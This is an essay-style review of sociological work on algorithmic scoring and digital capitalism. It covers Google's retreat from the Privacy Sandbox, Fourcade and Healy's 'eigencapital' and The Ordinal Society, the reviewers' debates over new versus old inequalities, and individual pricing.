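Google announced the Privacy Sandbox in 2019 and intended to remove third-party cookies from Chrome once the new tools were ready. In 2024 it decided to keep the cookies and let users choose. By June 2025, according to the CMA (2025), it no longer planned to prompt users about them. In October 2025 it announced that it would retire most of the Sandbox. Gu and colleagues say that their findings and those of other studies informed Google's decision to give up on replacing cookies.

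Few companies had been using the tools anyway. For *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2026), Grib, Verna and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week for six months. They found that use of most Sandbox tools was already declining before Google's announcement. Half of the sites had adopted a newer kind of cookie that works separately on each site, so a third party can't use it to recognise a visitor elsewhere. But 75% still used ordinary third-party cookies.

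Chrome users can block third-party cookies in the browser's privacy settings, according to InternetUA's *У Chrome можна вимкнути активність у вебі та блокувати сторонні cookie* (October 2026). Advertising companies can still track those who never change the setting.

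## What did later arguments about algorithmic power keep and change?

In her address, Fourcade explains how a company might profit from people's records, but not why companies collect so many before they know what to do with them. Fourcade and Healy (2017) take up that question in *Seeing like a market*. Their article appeared in January 2017, six months before the printed address, which cites it. The two pieces are companions, but much of Fourcade's later work follows the article more closely.

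### Collect first, find a use later

Fourcade and Healy think modern organisations obey a "data imperative", collecting data because professionals recommend it, other organisations already do it, and technology makes it possible. They consider the technological reason the most powerful, and sum it up as "we do these things because we can". A company may therefore keep chat logs, phone calls and images that nobody can yet analyse, because it assumes they will be valuable one day. This helps explain why companies might go on collecting data even if Törnberg is right that much of it is inaccurate.

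The article's other main idea is that a person's record works as a kind of capital. Pierre Bourdieu had already used "capital" for advantages besides money, such as cultivated taste and useful connections. Fourcade and Healy add the advantage or disadvantage that people draw from their measured digital record. They call it "übercapital" or "eigencapital", and prefer the second name in later work. People with a good record get better prices and service, and kinder treatment.

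The prefix "eigen" comes from the algebra that analysts use to reduce many measures to a few. Suppose a company measures how punctually its customers pay bills and how steadily they work. It puts both measures on the same scale and finds a correlation of 0.6, so the correlation matrix has eigenvalues of 1.6 and 0.4. The eigenvector for 1.6 weights the two measures equally, so a single score that adds them captures 1.6/2, or 80%, of the variation between customers. The score misses the remaining 20%, which separates punctual payers with unsteady jobs from late payers with steady ones.

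Fourcade and Healy expect people to treat such scores as judgments of character, because the scores seem to record only what someone chose to do. A borrower who misses a payment through bad luck looks careless, while one whose parents pay the bill looks prudent. This argument keeps the address's link between merit and price, and adds a score that connects the two.

They also distinguish between a person's standing and the money a company can make from her, which the address does not do clearly. Someone with very little eigencapital can be a valuable customer, and companies may pay a lot for lists of people with gambling problems. A woman on such a list might rank low with a lender and high with a casino. This distinction describes Schüll's gambler better than "aligned" or "unhinged" does, because it doesn't require us to decide whose goal she has strayed from.

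In 2017 Fourcade and Healy wrote that eigencapital existed "mainly in potentia" and that companies still produced absurd product recommendations and bizarre advertisements.

### Classification that people cannot see

*The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) compares machine learning with two older institutions, the bureaucracy and the market. Its title adapts "high modernism," the political scientist James Scott's term for states' ambition to simplify society so that officials could read and manage it. For example, officials imposed surnames to tax people and rebuilt the streets of Paris to make the city easier to control.

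Like bureaucracy, high-tech modernism sorts people into categories, but its categories are narrower and change more easily. Netflix places each viewer in one of more than 2,000 "microcommunities". Her choice of film can move her to another and could in principle lead the system to create a new one.

The system resembles a market in how it adjusts. If bread becomes scarce, its price rises and shoppers buy less, without an official rationing it. Netflix's categories can likewise shift as people watch, without anyone redrawing them by hand. But a shopper can see the price of bread and object to it, as Thompson's rioters did, while a viewer doesn't usually know which group she is in or how she got there.

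Farrell and Fourcade think this changes how people can respond. They draw on the philosopher Ian Hacking's observation that people who know how an institution classifies them may come to fit the description or fight it, and that the institution may then revise its categories. In the newer version of this loop, software assigns a person to a category without her knowledge, shows her something, records her reaction and reclassifies her. Her behaviour still changes the categories, but she has no chance to argue about them.

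Credit in the United States is their main example. Until the 1970s, lenders routinely judged applicants by sex or race, or by stand-ins such as marital status and neighbourhood. They avoided poor, mostly Black areas, a practice called redlining, and anyone could see the pattern on a map. After the law banned such discrimination, lenders turned to individual scores, which were harder for borrowers to contest together. Some lenders have since used signals as weak as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. A rejected applicant is unlikely to guess that her battery level counted against her, let alone find others with the same complaint.

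People who could see a classification had a chance to oppose it, but this did not guarantee a remedy. Farrell and Fourcade acknowledge that democratic governments often ignored complaints about the older categories, especially from marginalised groups.

Farrell and Fourcade do not cite the address or use the word "unhingement", so we should not treat their essay as developing it directly. Still, they describe something close to the address's tracker, since companies learn from whatever people do. They also avoid one of the address's ambiguities, because a viewer whose taste in films changes has not missed a target. The address's moral concern is mostly with self-worth, but Farrell and Fourcade also ask how people come to trust search results, popularity and their own research over the judgment of experts.

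### Steering and sorting

The fly at Schiphol is the same for every man, whereas Yeung's "hypernudge" is a prompt that software keeps adapting to each user. Farrell and Fourcade's loop can work this way too, but it also covers cases in which nobody is steering a person's choice, such as when a lender rejects an applicant because of her phone battery.

Farrell and Fourcade distinguish their view more sharply from Shoshana Zuboff's in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). They say she emphasises how platforms try to manipulate people's wants and beliefs, which "might or might not succeed". They worry more that people have come to think their freedom depends on a system in which anyone can be an expert and an algorithm sorts out the results.

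Farrell and Fourcade have good reason not to base their argument on successful manipulation. The average nudge in large government trials had a small effect, and Fourcade and Healy point out that Facebook's experiment on users' emotions also had a small effect, although the public backlash was much larger. But Farrell and Fourcade do not measure how many people hold the belief that worries them, so their alternative is no better tested.

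Fourcade had not always kept this distance from Zuboff. In the address she borrows Zuboff's term "surveillance assets" for the records that a company like Stackup would own, and her account of slot machines and phones is also about manipulation. Fourcade and Johns (2020), in *Loops, ladders and links*, cite the address once on this point, alongside Schüll's book, when they discuss apps that use intermittent rewards to keep people hooked. They then say they worry less about the numbing of individual minds, a concern they associate with Zuboff, than about poor people whose data expose them to punitive treatment. By 2020 Fourcade still accepted the argument about compulsion but no longer made it central.

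### New inequalities or old ones?

Fourcade and Healy brought much of this work together in *The Ordinal Society* (2024). They argue that measuring, scoring and ranking people has become the usual way to allocate goods and opportunities. Reviewers in two journals debated the book with them in 2025.

Chorev (2025), in *Symposium on The Ordinal Society*, argues that if the ordinal society is new, it should produce new kinds of inequality, yet the book often shows technology reproducing or magnifying old ones, such as those of race and class. She points to a possible answer in Fourcade and Healy's earlier work on credit. Scoring brought more people into the market, but lenders charged them different prices according to risk. An old inequality could therefore persist through worse credit terms rather than exclusion.

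Fourcade and Healy don't address this tension directly. In their reply, they say that statistical methods can predict whether someone belongs to a familiar category, such as an ethnic or age group, and can also find new groups that cut across the familiar ones. We can't tell from this which matters more for people's chances. To find out, we would need to know how much of the difference in people's prices or loan terms remains after accounting for the older categories.

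Chorev also asks why anyone would want a single ranking of everybody. A credit card company and a university need to know different things about a person, so each should prefer its own measure. She adds that Bourdieu was interested in how people convert one kind of capital into another, as when the newly rich send their children to elite schools, and that a total score would hide such conversions.

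Fourcade and Healy answer that they never predicted a single score. They say a credit score represents eigencapital about as poorly as a diploma represents cultural capital. They accept the point about conversion and find it especially interesting online, because influence there already comes as a number and is easier to exchange for money. Their clarification makes the concept more plausible but harder to measure. If eigencapital is whatever in a person's record matters to a particular institution, we can identify it only one institution at a time.

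### Do companies set prices person by person?

In 2017 Fourcade and Healy described perfect price discrimination as the "natural end point" of these developments. A seller that achieved it would charge each customer the most she was willing to pay. Suppose three people would pay at most 10, 20 and 30 dollars for the same item. The best single price is 20 dollars, which brings in 40 dollars from two buyers. With individual prices, the seller would bring in 60 dollars.

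Greta Krippner, another contributor to the symposium, doubts that companies have moved as far toward individual scoring as the book implies. Insurers still set prices largely by groups such as gender, age and marital status, even though car insurers advertise devices that measure how a customer brakes and corners, and health insurers offer trackers. They have found it hard to combine individual scores with these categories, and many have not adopted the new methods at all. Krippner cites *The Revolution That Did Not Happen*, a study of car insurance in the 2010s.

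Fourcade and Healy reply that existing laws let insurers keep their old categories, which weakens the incentive to change, and that the industry is "catching up fast". They also see no fundamental difference between a set of groups with prices attached and a set of individual scores. This is formally true, because both are rules that turn facts about a person into a price.

The difference matters to the address's argument, though. Suppose an insurer charges every man under 25 the same 2,000 dollars a year. A careful 22-year-old can't lower his premium by driving better, so he has no target to pursue. If the insurer scored his braking, he would have a reason to change how he drives and perhaps to feel proud of it. Insurers that price by group can still treat people unequally, but they are not aligning anyone in Fourcade's sense.

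Retailers can buy tools for more individual pricing, according to initial findings that US Federal Trade Commission staff published in January 2025. The staff had obtained documents from companies that supply these tools. The suppliers had at least 250 clients, including grocers and clothing shops, and their tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history and even mouse movements. But the staff used hypothetical examples to show how a retailer might use this information. They did not estimate how many shoppers had paid a different price because of it, so the findings do not establish that individual pricing is common.

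An insurer that charges a reckless driver more may only be covering the cost of his accidents, but a shop that charges a hurried customer more for the same thermometer faces no extra cost, so it profits directly from what it knows about her. The shop's pricing is closer to what Fourcade calls unhingement, and Krippner's evidence doesn't cover it.

### Which countries, and what could people do?

Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra asks where the ordinal society exists. Smartphones are common in Mexico and Brazil, and people there use Facebook more per head than Americans do, but neither country has a direct equivalent of Credit Karma, a company that helps people track and manage their credit. Middle-class people in Mexico City may therefore have less reason to watch their credit scores than people with similar incomes in Atlanta. He expects differences within countries too, for example between a porter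 at a Cambridge college and a young service worker in Manchester who uses Instagram to choose a place for brunch.

Fourcade and Healy agree that such variation matters, and say that their two main cases, the United States and China, are very different. They concede that targeted advertising is probably less pervasive in poorer countries. They suggest that ranking may spread there through politics and through governments that use digital systems to pay benefits. Chorev's example of India's biometric identity system, which allowed citizens without documents to receive welfare, shows that such systems can help people as well as expose them.

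This concession limits how far the address applies. The tracker it describes depends on advertisers who will pay to follow people, but a state that scores benefit claimants has other motives. Fourcade and Healy also say that the outcome was not inevitable. In their account, the decisive moment came when web companies made advertising their main source of revenue.

The other reviews concerned remedies. Michelle Jackson objected that the book criticises digital capitalism without saying what to do about it, and suggested that people could either reform the system from within or try to take control of data and algorithms. Hatim Rahman wanted to hear more about how people resist, and how they might use the same tools to restore power to marginalised groups.

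Fourcade and Healy (2025), in *Tales of light and darkness*, reply that people can and do fight particular systems, but that ranking is now so widespread that a unified challenge is hard to imagine. People also enjoy these services. Citing Juan del Nido's study of taxis in Buenos Aires, Fourcade and Healy ask whether a government can really outlaw something like Uber when so many people want it. People who are focused on improving their own position also have less reason to act together.

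These are plausible reasons why a general revolt is unlikely, but they do not excuse the lack of more modest proposals. The history of American credit shows that a law against particular practices can change how a whole industry classifies people. Reformers did not get the result they had hoped for, because lenders found less visible ways to distinguish between borrowers. This outcome is an argument for better-designed rules, and Fourcade and Healy's knowledge of how scoring works would help in writing them.

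### Does control still depend on self-worth?

In the same reply, Fourcade and Healy write that control in an ordinal society "bypasses subjectivity to mold behavior directly". This seems to contradict the address, in which alignment depends largely on people's sense of their own worth, such as the pride that brings a cyclist back to Strava. In the abstract of her French excerpt, Fourcade writes that digital capitalism reconstructs moral intuitions by "subjecting self-worth to external and quantifiable monitoring".

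But Fourcade has made both claims from the beginning. In the address, Fourcade says the fly nudges a man "unconsciously", without appealing to his pride. In 2017 Fourcade and Healy wrote that computers had "bypassed the problem of the agent's inner life", and soon afterwards that "metrics become moral injunctions". The 2025 reply also says that algorithms produce moral intuitions about who deserves what.

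The claims are compatible if they refer to different parts of the same business. An Instagram user can see her likes but not all the categories advertisers can use to find her. The likes give her a reason to post, and her posts help the company categorise her. Her self-worth matters when likes prompt her to post, but not when the company categorises her, because it can sell access to her whatever she thinks of herself.

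Hidden classifications, however, cannot have every effect that Fourcade attributes to scores. People cannot feel ashamed of a score they don't know exists, so a measure used in secret, such as phone battery level, cannot become an economic morality. Someone refused a loan may feel judged, but will not know what to do differently. To the extent that Farrell and Fourcade are right about invisible loops, there is less room for alignment through self-worth.

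Many scores remain visible, and Fourcade and Johns describe how much effort people put into them. Snapchat ranks a user's friendships, mostly by how often the friends interact online. Tinder sold half-hour "boosts" in visibility for $1.99, and an industry of analytics apps helps people improve their standing on other platforms. This process hardly bypasses subjectivity, since, as Fourcade and Johns argue, such users discipline themselves to meet a standard and also look to the data to discover who they are.

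Companies may also drop a score because they think it hurts users too much. Tinder gave up its single desirability score and now relies more on matching people with similar tastes. Fourcade and Johns presume the change was meant to make rejection hurt less. Tinder could still sort its users without ranking them on one scale.

The 2025 statement is therefore accurate for defaults, fraud checks and hidden prices, but too broad for the ordinal society as a whole. This also affects Fourcade and Healy's argument that control is hard to oppose partly because it does not need to persuade anyone. A visible score works only while people care about it, and they can stop caring or agree among themselves on a limit, as Burawoy's machine operators did.
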